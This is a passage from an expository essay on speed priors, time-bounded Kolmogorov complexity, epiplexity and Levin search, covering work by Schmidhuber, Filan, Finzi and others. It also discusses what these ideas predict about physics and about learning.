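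The same proof fails for S_Fast because doubling the length squares the probability. For n coin flips, μ(x) is 2^(−n), but the proof gives S_Fast a lower bound of only about 2^(−2n). The gap is n bits, so the bound on the loss grows as fast as the number of predictions and guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast lacks a useful bound for random data, but they left the question open.

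A rough calculation suggests that the predictor could become overconfident. If a source produces a 1 with probability 0.8, an efficient code uses about 0.32 bits for each 1 and 2.32 for each 0. Doubling those lengths turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 16 to 1, so the predictor might give the next 1 a probability of about 94 percent instead of 80. It would still guess the more likely bit, but anyone who relied on its probabilities, such as an insurer, would lose money.

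This gap might not matter on Schmidhuber's own assumptions, since he thinks a deterministic machine generates all data. But a forecaster sees only a small part of the universe's history. Even if Schmidhuber is right, the effects of the rest would look very much like noise in the forecaster's data.

### The time it takes to compute the priors

The speed priors penalize the computation time of the process that generated the data, but they don't account for the time the predictor needs to compute the prior, which can be far longer.

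Adding up the contributions found by the phased search gives an approximation of S_Fast(x). After k phases, the missing contributions total at most 2^(−k). For a string of n bits, S_Fast(x) is never much below 2^(−2n), because a program can always print the string bit by bit. A good approximation therefore needs only somewhat more than 2n phases, and running them takes time exponential in n.

The known method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time because of long programs. After k phases, up to 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits may still be missing. Each could run for as few as k + 1 steps, so together they could contribute 1/(k + 1). The missing part therefore shrinks only as 1/k, and getting it well below 2^(−n) for a string of n bits takes more than 2ⁿ phases. A ten-bit string needs over a thousand phases, and the last of them takes more than 2^1000 steps. Filan and colleagues did not show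 that doubly exponential time is necessary, so a cleverer method might be much faster.

They did show that neither prior can be closely approximated in polynomial time. The proof adapts Putnam's argument that M cannot be computed, replacing computability with polynomial time. If a program could closely approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, another polynomial-time program could generate the sequence that always continues with the bit that is less likely under the approximation. A predictor using the approximation would get every bit wrong, contradicting the loss bound, which allows only logarithmically many mistakes. A similar argument works for S_Fast. Sterkenburg concludes from arguments of this kind that there can be no universal prediction method.

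The proof uses a special sequence, and others are easier. If a polynomial-time program generates the data, one can approximate S_Fast along the resulting sequence in polynomial time, while the known method for S_Kt still takes exponential time. However, S_Kt has the better guarantee when the data are random.

A quantum computer would give only a limited speedup. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a quantum algorithm for a version of the speed prior with programs of fixed length. Its quadratic speedup reduces a trillion steps to about a million. The paper also gives reasons to suspect that the problem is #P-complete, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle, which would make an exponential speedup unlikely.

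Efficient prediction is also possible if we accept a weaker guarantee. Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time method can predict data from any sufficiently simple distribution, if we set limits in advance on the distribution's computation time and description length. The method may fail on distributions that slightly exceed these limits, whereas S_Kt doesn't require us to set them. More recently, Goldberg and colleagues showed that efficient prediction would be possible if we could efficiently estimate time-bounded complexity.

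### Predictions about physics

Schmidhuber also applied the speed prior to the universe as a whole. If the history of our universe is a sample from S_Fast, he argued, several things follow:

- The universe will probably not get many times older than it is now.
- Events that look random, such as radioactive decay, come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random.
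- Large-scale quantum computers will not work well.
- Algorithms that need truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well.

The first prediction is that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the chance that it lasts another 14 trillion years would be below one in a thousand. This assumes that later stages of its history take about as much computation as earlier ones. Schmidhuber acknowledged that nobody can check the prediction.

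For the second prediction, he suggested another look at beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at an apparently random moment. He thought the lack of evidence for a pattern might be due only to how few people had looked for one. *Anomalies in Radioactive Decay Rates* (2020) lists many searches for changes in the rate of decay, for example during solar flares. But a pseudorandom generator could determine the exact moments of decay without changing the average rate, so these searches might not detect it.

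Statistical tests of randomness don't settle the matter either. Zafar, Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Randomness from Radiation*, generated random numbers from the beta emitters cobalt-60 and strontium-90 and ran a standard set of tests on them, but good pseudorandom generators pass such tests too. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, used tests designed to detect whether a program could have produced the bits, and found no strong advantage for quantum bits over pseudorandom ones. Schmidhuber's view predicts this result, but tests that were too weak would also produce it, and Abbott and colleagues called some of their results ambiguous. According to *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (2021), it is still unknown whether any quantum device is certain to produce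 sequences that meet a strict algorithmic standard of randomness.

The prediction is also hard to refute, because a generator may exist even if no one has found it. Schmidhuber's example is the second billion binary digits of π, which look random although a very short program prints them. In 2003 he conceded that his prediction was "verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a fixed time interval".

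A more serious objection concerns entangled particles, whose measured properties remain correlated at any distance. In a Bell test, two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each choose one of two settings in every round and record one of two outcomes. The correlations are too strong for any deterministic rule in which each outcome depends only on that experimenter's own setting, so in a deterministic account at least one outcome, say Bob's, must also depend on Alice's setting.

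Bendersky, Senno and colleagues proved in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) that Bob could use this dependence to receive messages from Alice if a program computed his outcomes within a known time limit. If they were far enough apart, the messages would arrive faster than light. In some rounds, Alice and Bob use settings they agreed on beforehand. Bob looks for the first program within the time limit that matches all his outcomes so far in those rounds, and after finitely many wrong guesses he finds one that predicts his outcomes correctly. In the remaining rounds, Alice encodes a message in her settings, and Bob reads it by comparing his outcomes with what the program predicts for each of her possible settings. The program that produces the outcomes must be unable to predict which rounds carry the message, since otherwise it could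 behave differently in them.

This theorem covers fast pseudorandom generators, so anyone who accepts Schmidhuber's prediction must either allow messages faster than light or reject one of the theorem's assumptions. The most likely one to reject is that the schedule is unpredictable. If a single program runs the whole universe, it also determines which settings Alice and Bob choose and when, so it could coordinate the outcomes with their choices. This reply is consistent, but it makes the correlations look like a conspiracy. The theorem also sets no limit on how many rounds Bob needs, so it doesn't lead to a practical experiment.

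The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test, and recent results count against it. Schmidhuber made it because he thought large quantum computations would consume exponentially growing resources. In October 2026, controlling errors was still "a monumental task", according to *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'* (Starr, 2026). A month later, *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Quantinuum's Helios processor had reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent. In December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described a machine with 70 error-corrected qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, that needed 15 minutes for a calculation that would take ordinary supercomputers years.

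Writing down the full state of 70 qubits takes 2⁷⁰ numbers, or about 10²¹, which is the kind of computational demand Schmidhuber had in mind. He did not define "large scale", and someone may find a much faster way to do the same calculation on an ordinary computer. But each larger machine that works makes his prediction harder to defend.

The fourth prediction is difficult to test separately, because good pseudorandom inputs normally serve an algorithm just as well as random ones.

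### Whether nature's costs resemble ours

All of these predictions depend on computation time as measured on a reference machine that we choose. Even if a resource-limited machine generates the universe, there is no obvious reason to expect that computations that are slow on that machine would also be slow on ours.

Our machine need not be very similar to nature's for S_Fast to predict well. Schmidhuber considered data from a less efficient program, or from a different machine, and argued that S_Fast still predicts well as long as it assigns all data at least a constant fraction of the probability that the true process assigns them. In the error bound for deterministic sequences, running time appears as ln s, so if our machine is a thousand times slower than nature's, the bound rises by a total of about 7, however long the sequence. If our machine needs the square of nature's time, the ln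 s term doubles but remains logarithmic in n.

The bound gives no useful guarantee if our machine is exponentially slower than nature. If nature produces n bits in about n steps and our machine needs 2ⁿ steps, the bound on the total error is at least 0.69n, which is worse than the total error of 0.5n from guessing every bit with a coin.

Quantum computers may be a real case of this, since nobody knows an efficient way to simulate large ones on ordinary machines. A speed prior with a quantum computer as its reference machine would penalize quantum computations only lightly, so it would no longer support the argument that large quantum computers won't work. That prediction therefore depends on Schmidhuber's choice of an ordinary computer at least as much as on the postulate, and if it proved false, that would be evidence mainly against the choice.

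The loss bounds don't depend on the postulate. They hold whenever a program can generate the data, or estimate their probabilities, in polynomial time on our machine, whether or not nature's resources are limited. Someone could use S_Kt just because they expect such data. The postulate matters only for the further claim that slow-to-compute data are improbable in themselves.

### Expecting further compression

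This claim also affects when researchers should stop looking for a shorter explanation. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) asked how much shorter an explanation is likely to get with more computing time. As the time limit rises, shorter but slower programs can finish, and the length of the shortest one falls in sudden drops. Someone who has watched this process may want to know whether another drop is coming.

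The answer depends on where the string came from, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber compared three priors. Under the length prior, the probability of a string depends only on its length. The algorithmic prior is Solomonoff's, and the speed prior is of the S_Fast type. They measured computing time in bits so that the results would not depend on the machine. A time of b bits is the longest that any b-bit program can run before it halts. This is the busy beaver function of b, which grows faster than any computable function.

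Under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, each further bit on the time scale without a drop in program length roughly halves the chance of another drop. So the best sign that a string will compress further is that it did so recently. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. Further compression is much more likely under the algorithmic prior, however. If the shortest program so far is 100 bits longer than the current point on the time scale, another drop is about 99 times as likely as under the length prior, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times as large.

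Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop is approximately zero. If a program first finishes after a busy beaver number of steps, the prior divides its weight by that number. A researcher who believed in this prior would treat the best explanation found so far as final.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that this result is partly an artifact of such extreme running times. They also ran every program up to a certain length on three simple universal systems: 2-tag systems (which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters), the cellular automaton Rule 110, and a minimal programming language. They tried about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs respectively, for up to 100,000 steps each. With that limit, the penalty for running time is at most the logarithm of 100,000, or about 17 bits. The speed prior reduced the expected progress much less than in the theory. For Rule 110,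 its results were fairly close to the algorithmic prior's, because no program finishes very quickly on that system and running times differ less.

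## Complexity under a fixed time budget

Levin complexity and the speed priors put a price on running time. Time-bounded complexity, K^t, sets a limit of t steps instead, and a program that meets it gains nothing by finishing early. The two approaches are closely related. If we work out K^t(x) for every possible limit, we get a curve, and Levin complexity is the lowest value on that curve once we add the logarithm of the time:

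Kt(x) = min over t of { K^t(x) + log₂ t }

A price therefore picks a point on the curve automatically, while a limit leaves someone to pick it by hand.

### What a limit assumes about the observer

The curve never rises as the time limit increases, because a program that finishes within t steps also finishes within any longer limit. It stays flat except for sudden drops. For the four programs that reproduce the 20-bit device, it drops once when the limit is long enough for the direct algorithm to finish, and again when it is long enough for the brute-force search.

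K^t(x) reaches K(x) once t is as large as the running time of the shortest program, but it may stay constant over a long range of t and then drop again. Each K^t(x) is therefore a computable upper bound on K(x), but we usually can't tell how far above K(x) it is.

Fortnow motivates the limit by asking what good a small program is if it "takes the life of the universe" to produce its output. Choosing t means assuming an observer who can wait at most t steps and doesn't care about time within that limit. The observer also starts with the shortest program, since K^t counts the steps needed to run it but not the effort of finding it.

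Whether the observer may toss coins can also make a large difference to complexity. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) surveys measures in which a program only has to print x with probability at least two thirds. In 2022, the fastest known deterministic method for constructing an n-bit prime took about 2^(n/2) steps, which gives the prime it finds a Levin complexity of about n/2. With coin tosses, infinitely many primes have a complexity that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

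### Strings that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. The numerical library JAX, for example, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

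Suppose a hypothetical generator has 2,000 bits of code and turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits in ten million steps. A program of about 2,256 bits, containing the generator and the seed, can produce each output. So K is at most about 2,256, as is K^t for any limit of ten million steps or more, and Kt is at most about 2,279. For a million real coin flips, all three would almost certainly be close to a million.

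An observer who sees the output but not the seed can't use this short program. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years, and for a good generator no known method is much faster. The string therefore looks random to this observer, although it is highly regular as measured by K^t. Its K^t is low because the generator runs quickly once the seed is known.

The speed prior S_Kt treats this string in the same way. Its error bound for deterministic sequences is about 1,580 errors over the million bits, while guessing by coin flip would produce about 500,000. The predictor would learn the sequence almost perfectly, but it would need an enormous amount of computation, which the bound doesn't count.

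### The cost of finding the program

Complexity theorists have studied this second cost for decades. According to Allender, a version of time-bounded complexity appears in Kolmogorov's 1965 paper, and Levin developed Kt in the early 1970s. Interest surged in the early 1980s, when Michael Sipser, Juris Hartmanis and Ker-I Ko each proposed a definition. Ko wanted to connect the new work on pseudorandom generators with older definitions of randomness.

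Ko also studied a problem now known as MINKT. Given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, the problem is to decide whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. MINKT is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, because one can check a proposed program by running it for t steps. As of October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still listed as open the question of whether MINKT is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Levin worked on this question in the early 1970s, before Ko, and hoped to include a theorem about it in his famous paper on NP-completeness. Many standard proofs still work if every program can consult the same black box of answers. Ko constructed black boxes for which MINKT is not NP-complete, so proofs of that kind can't show that it is.

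MINKT is hard if pseudorandom generators exist, even if it is not NP-complete. Anyone who could compute K^t quickly could recognize the generator's outputs, because their K^t is about 2,256, while nearly all other strings of that length have a K^t close to a million.

Pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Another candidate takes a short program and returns what it prints within t steps, so inverting it means finding a short program that prints a given output within t steps.

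Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass made this connection exact in 2020. They showed, as Lu and Oliveira report, that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard on average to estimate K^t for a random string, where t is a fixed polynomial. This is stronger than the argument from generators, which needs an estimator that works for every string, because pseudorandom strings are so rare that an estimator could be wrong about all of them and still be right about almost all others. Under the theorem, an estimator that is accurate for most strings would be enough to rule out one-way functions.

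### From compression to learning

The survey by Goldberg and colleagues extends this connection to learning. Many of the results they collect turn a method for recognizing compressible data into a learning algorithm. The algorithm can produce a hypothesis or a prediction, even though the original method only detects that a short program exists.

They also rank five kinds of learning by difficulty. The hardest is predicting how any sequence generated by a short, fast randomized program will continue. In the easiest, the learner only has to do slightly better than chance, on average over target functions and inputs that efficient procedures generate. If an efficient method could do even this for every small circuit, one-way functions would not exist. So if cryptography is secure, there is no efficient general method for finding the short program that generated the data. This is consistent with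 the success of machine learning, because systems in practical use are not guaranteed to learn arbitrary circuits.

One older theorem in the survey separates the value of a short program from its speed. Suppose someone sees the device's answers to m random inputs and finds a program of at most ℓ bits that gets them all right. With probability at least 1 − δ, that program is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, provided that

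m ≥ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error rate of 1 percent and a confidence of 99 percent, a 600-bit program needs about 42,000 examples and a 300-bit program about 21,000. A program as long as the lookup table would need 73 million, far more than the number of possible inputs, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. Running time doesn't appear in the formula, so a slow search that fits the observations generalizes as reliably as a fast program of the same length. Its slowness matters only when someone has to find it or run it.

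### Vovk's predictor and Bennett's logical depth

Vovk's 1989 predictor applies a fixed budget to forecasting by limiting the source's description length and computing time in advance. Given n = one million bits of data and room for n² programs, a hypothetical predictor that averaged the forecasts of every program within such limits would cover a trillion programs, but only descriptions of up to about 40 bits. The direct algorithm for the device has 600 bits, so it would be far too long to include. S_Kt has no such cutoff, and its guarantee weakens only gradually as the source's description gets longer or its computation gets slower.

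Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print a string. It measures running time without limiting or penalizing it. A string is deep if every program close to the minimum length takes a long time to print it. A million coin flips are shallow because the shortest program more or less copies them out, and a million alternating bits are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly.

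Because of the word "nearly", a program that is trivially shorter but vastly slower does not determine the depth. But someone has to choose how many extra bits to allow, and the depth can depend on that choice. If fewer than 300 extra bits are allowed, the brute-force search is the only one of the device's four programs that qualifies, so the depth is 2⁴⁰ steps per answer. If 300 are allowed, the direct algorithm also qualifies, and the depth falls to a thousand steps per answer.

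Reporting depth separately keeps information that a combined score loses. A reader who knows that the device has a complexity of 300 bits and a depth of 2⁴⁰ can see that the short explanation is impractical. But depth doesn't help with the pseudorandom string, whose short program takes only ten million steps, so the string is hardly deeper than a million coin flips.

The gap K^t(x) − K(x) is the number of bits that the time limit adds to the shortest description of x. Fortnow describes how this gap relates to average running time. Suppose inputs arrive with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K^t(x)). An algorithm then runs in polynomial time on average exactly when its time on every input is at most exponential in the sum of the gap and the logarithm of the input's length. Such an algorithm can be slow only on inputs with a lot of regularity that programs within the limit can't exploit.

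### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for an observer who has the data but not the seed. The measure uses a two-part code, which first describes a model and then uses that model to encode the data. A model that assigns an outcome probability P(x) can encode it in about log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so more likely outcomes get shorter codes.

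Here a model is a program P that can do two things within T steps: draw a random sample, and compute the probability of any outcome. Among all such programs, let P* be the one with the smallest expected total length,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the random data X. The two parts of the minimum have separate names. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and it measures the structure that an observer with this budget can extract. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected length of the encoded data, which measures what still looks random.

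For a million coin flips, the best model assigns every sequence the same probability. A very short program can do this, so S_T is tiny and H_T is about a million bits. For a string of alternating bits, both S_T and H_T are small.

For the outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a random seed, Finzi and colleagues prove that H_T is at least n − 2 − nε and that S_T is at most a constant plus nε. Here n is the output length, T is any polynomial limit, and ε is the tiny advantage that an efficient test can have in telling the outputs from truly random strings. To see why, suppose a fast model gave the outputs unusually high probabilities. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−j) strings can have a probability of 2^(−(n−j)) or more, so a truly random string is among them with a chance of at most 2^(−j). Checking for such a high probability would then be an efficient way to tell the outputs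 from random strings, and by assumption no good one exists.

Unlike K^t, epiplexity classifies pseudorandom data as noise, because X is random and the model has to be chosen before the seed is drawn. If the seed were fixed, X would always be the same million bits, and a program containing that seed would predict them perfectly. The total would then be about 2,256 bits, with no entropy left. For a single fixed string, epiplexity also leaves out the computation needed to find the best program.

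Finzi and colleagues also explain why they didn't add a time limit to sophistication, an older measure that splits the shortest description of one string into a program for its structure and an input for the rest. The program must halt on every input. This rules out using an interpreter as the "structure" of every string, because an interpreter runs forever on some inputs. But under a time limit, an interpreter with a clock can stop after t steps. It then halts on every input, so every string has the same tiny sophistication.

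Epiplexity avoids this collapse by requiring the model to compute probabilities. An interpreter with a time limit can produce samples quickly from coin flips, but the probability of an output is a sum over all the inputs that lead to it. A fast way to compute that sum would make it possible to distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones.

### Estimating epiplexity with neural networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. The size of a network's stored weights would greatly overstate how much it had learned, so they instead describe the training process that produces the weights.

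The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, estimates epiplexity from the training curve. Before the network trains on each piece of data, the method records the loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode that piece. Epiplexity is roughly the area between this curve and its final level. For example, if the loss starts at 8 bits per token and falls steadily to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is half of 5 × 1,000,000, or 2.5 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

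The prequential method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and relies on an identity that fails under time limits. Requential coding is more rigorous. It trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, and the description only has to cover the differences between their predictions. This produces an actual code with a known running time, but takes 2 to 10 times longer than the prequential method. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

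In both methods, the budget covers training the network as well as using it to encode the data. It therefore includes the computation used by one particular way of finding a model, whereas in the formal definition it covers only running the best program.

### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use the measure to explain three cases where standard information theory seems to conflict with experience.

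In the standard theory, a deterministic computation can't add more information than the length of its program. Yet the chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and a short learning algorithm, and ended with tens of millions of parameters that encode superhuman play. Computation can create information when the measure of information limits computing time. For example, a pseudorandom generator that expands a k-bit seed into an n-bit output raises time-bounded entropy from about k bits to about n.

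An experiment with cellular automata suggests that structure can increase too. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 gave little entropy and little epiplexity, rule 30 gave a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity, and rule 54 gave a moderate amount of entropy and a lot of epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are almost equally long and equally fast, so given the starting rows, K, Kt and K^t with a generous time limit are nearly the same for all three datasets.

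The second paradox is about order. In the standard theory, learning X and then Y gives as much information as learning Y and then X. For an observer with limited time, this fails when Y is a one-way function of X, because Y is easy to predict from X but X is hard to predict from Y. To test for a similar effect, the team trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on chess games in two formats. Giving the final board before the moves led to higher entropy and epiplexity than giving the moves first, except at small budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, the board-first network did as well as the moves-first network at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

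The third idea is that a model can't usefully contain more than the process that generated its data. A mystery writer can pick the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. In one experiment, networks predicted four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five starting cells hidden. Hiding cells barely lengthens the generating program, but epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, and the computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially, as if the network were trying every combination. In a more extreme case described by Goldberg and colleagues, even a learner with the full code that generates the examples may be unable to predict the label of a given input, if a suitable kind of one-way function exists.

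In another experiment, the simplest explanation also depended on the budget. Networks predicted the state of rule 54 after 64 steps, either directly or through 16 intermediate stages. At smaller budgets, the direct approach gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with computing power. Finzi and colleagues think these networks learned a growing list of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the staged approach gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network could now simulate the rule step by step, which takes a shorter program but more computation.

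### Structure in text, chess and images

The same methods give estimates for ordinary training data. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. These results fit the observation that training on text tends to improve a wider range of abilities than training on images.

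For larger datasets, the team used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls with more data and larger models. With unlimited computing power and D tokens of data, the prequential estimate becomes

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly more data reduces the loss. Their values for language (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens) give a trillion tokens an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. That is only around 3 percent of the total information. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the figure is about 5 billion bits.

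The theoretical guarantee is very weak by comparison. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a million bits of data, this lower bound is on the order of 20 bits, so the evidence for large amounts of structure in real data comes from the experiments.

### Objections to a fixed budget

One objection is that the budget is arbitrary. Rule 54's epiplexity was low, then high, then low again as the budget grew, so each value depends on the budget as well as the data. Similarly, a short program that searches every line of play could replace AlphaZero's large network if time were unlimited. Finzi and colleagues accept that much simpler programs might explain natural data too, perhaps by simulating physics, but they expect these to be out of reach for any physically possible observer. That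 is a good reason to ignore budgets no observer could have, but it doesn't help to choose between a laptop's budget and a data center's. In that range, it seems better to report how epiplexity changes with the budget than to report a single value.

A tight time limit can also make a lookup table the best model. Suppose a model must predict the 20-bit device's answers to random questions, using at most 100 steps per answer. The direct algorithm is too slow, so of the options considered so far, only guessing and the table remain. Guessing adds one bit to the total description for each answer. Once there are more than about a million answers, storing the table gives a shorter description, and epiplexity jumps to more than a million bits. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it would be only 600 bits. High epiplexity can therefore come from a long list of memorized answers as well as from a rich set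 of patterns.

Testing a network on a different task can help tell these apart. The board-first chess network judged positions better, which suggests that it had learned something reusable, because memorized games would help little with new positions. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever its content, and doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

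The estimates also depend on the model family. Epiplexity dropped in the rule 54 experiment only because the team had included networks that worked in 16 stages. Networks with two, four or eight stages had no advantage over direct prediction. Changing how images are divided into tokens also raised the images' estimated epiplexity considerably. The team expects such errors to be too small to reverse large differences between datasets, which is plausible when the same kind of network suits all the datasets.

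This is less plausible when the data has a short program that training is unlikely to find. Suppose a dataset consists of the million bits from one run of the 2,000-bit generator. The true total would be about 2,256 bits, with almost no entropy. A neural network would almost certainly find no pattern, so the estimate would be a million bits of noise.

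## Levin search and program synthesis

Training a neural network can fail to find a short program that fits the data. Levin's universal search, announced in 1973, always finds such a program if one exists, although it may take impractically long. It works for any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number or finding a program that reproduces a list of examples. The search tries programs in order of their Levin complexity, so a program's score closely tracks the amount of computation needed to find it.

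### Searching in phases

Levin's search gives every program a limited number of steps and raises the limits in phases. It needs the limits because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop, so a searcher that ran each program to the end, starting with the shortest, could get stuck on one that never does. In phase i, the searcher runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits, and checks the program's output. If no output solves the problem, phase i + 1 begins.

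Within a phase, each additional bit of length halves a program's time. From one phase to the next, every program's time doubles. A program of ℓ bits that needs s steps can finish once 2^(i − ℓ) is at least s, or equivalently once

ℓ + log₂ s ≤ i

The left side is the program's Levin score, so the search finds the program in the first phase numbered at or above that score. Filan and colleagues define the speed prior S_Fast using the same phases.

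Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. The logarithm of 1,000 is just under 10, so the program's score is just under 30. In phase 29 it gets 512 steps, which is too few. In phase 30 it gets 1,024 steps and finishes.

The total work depends on how programs are encoded as bits. If the searcher tries every bit string, then in phase i it runs each of the 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ for up to 2^(i − ℓ) steps. Each length therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and the i lengths in the phase take at most i × 2^i. The first 30 phases add up to at most about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps, which take about a minute on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

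In a prefix-free code, no program is the beginning of another, so the shares 2^(−|p|) add up to at most one. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and all 30 phases take about 2 × 10⁹ steps, or two seconds. Someone who knew the program's length and running time in advance would still need about 10⁹ steps to run every 20-bit string for 1,000 steps. With a prefix-free code, not knowing the length and running time only about doubles the work.

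### Optimal up to a huge constant

Suppose that the best program for some type of problem has ℓ bits, and that it takes f(k) steps to solve a problem of size k and check the answer. With a prefix-free code, the search takes fewer than

4 × 2^ℓ × f(k) steps

One factor of two comes from rounding the score up to a whole phase, and the other from all the earlier phases, which together take less time than the last one. The rest of the constant, 2^ℓ, doesn't depend on k. As problems get larger, the search time therefore grows no faster than the best program's running time, even if nobody has thought of that program. Levin states that, in this sense, searching in order of Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor.

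The constant doubles with every bit of program length. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin on such constants: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." A 60-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps could take 75,000 years to find at a billion steps per second. A 100-bit program could take 80 million years on a supercomputer that does a billion billion steps per second. The 600-bit direct algorithm for the 20-bit device would first succeed in phase 610.

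Schmidhuber also estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the highest speed physics permits, might need a minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. By his estimate, a 300-bit program of the same kind could not be found for centuries, because nobody could gather enough additional mass in time.

Marcus Hutter reduced the multiplicative factor to just above one. His method searches mathematical proofs for programs proven to solve the problem within a proven time bound, so it also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. But searching through proofs adds a fixed delay, which Schmidhuber points out may also be huge.

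Levin search is practical only if the programs worth finding are short or the searcher has some other reason to try them early. The searcher can replace the shares 2^(−|p|) with any probabilities P(p) that add up to at most one, and the search time is then roughly s/P(p). Practical methods based on Levin search differ mostly in where they get these probabilities.

### Learning from earlier solutions

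The probabilities assigned to programs can come from experience. In adaptive Levin search, a program that solves one problem gets a higher probability when the search moves to the next. But a change that suits the first problem may slow down the search on the second.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, works through a series of tasks and stores every successful program. New programs can call the stored ones, copy and edit them, or change the probabilities of the instructions that come next. OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program and the other half on fresh programs, so a misleading earlier solution can slow it down by only about a factor of two.

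Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 30 disks take more than a billion. At the time, conventional planning programs, which search through the moves, tended to fail beyond 15 disks. OOPS instead searches for a program that produces the moves, and a short recursive program can do this for any number of disks.

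At first, OOPS couldn't solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos, for every n up to 30, which took about seven hours. After about three more days, OOPS had found a ten-instruction program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for every case up to 30 disks. The whole run took about four days on a personal computer and tested 94 billion beginnings of programs.

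The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions used in the earlier program for ones and twos, which helps because both tasks need recursion. The probability of finding a solution rose from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is like shortening the program from 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimated that the training made the search about a thousand times faster, so that it took days instead of years.

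The choice of instructions mattered even more. OOPS had 73 to choose from, including three made for this puzzle, but the solution needs only seven. Schmidhuber calculated that if OOPS had started with only those seven, all equally likely, the probability would have been about one in 800,000, which corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, like the one in the example. A good programming language can therefore eliminate much of the search, but someone has to design the language, and the search time doesn't include that effort.

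### Tree search guided by a policy

A trained neural network can also supply the probabilities. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's method to puzzles that a player solves with a sequence of moves. The possible sequences form a tree that branches at every move. A policy gives each move a probability, and the probability π of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Levin tree search always continues from the sequence with the lowest cost d/π, where d is the number of moves. The logarithm of this cost is

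log₂ (1/π) + log₂ d

This has the same form as Levin complexity, with log₂(1/π) in place of program length and the number of moves in place of running time.

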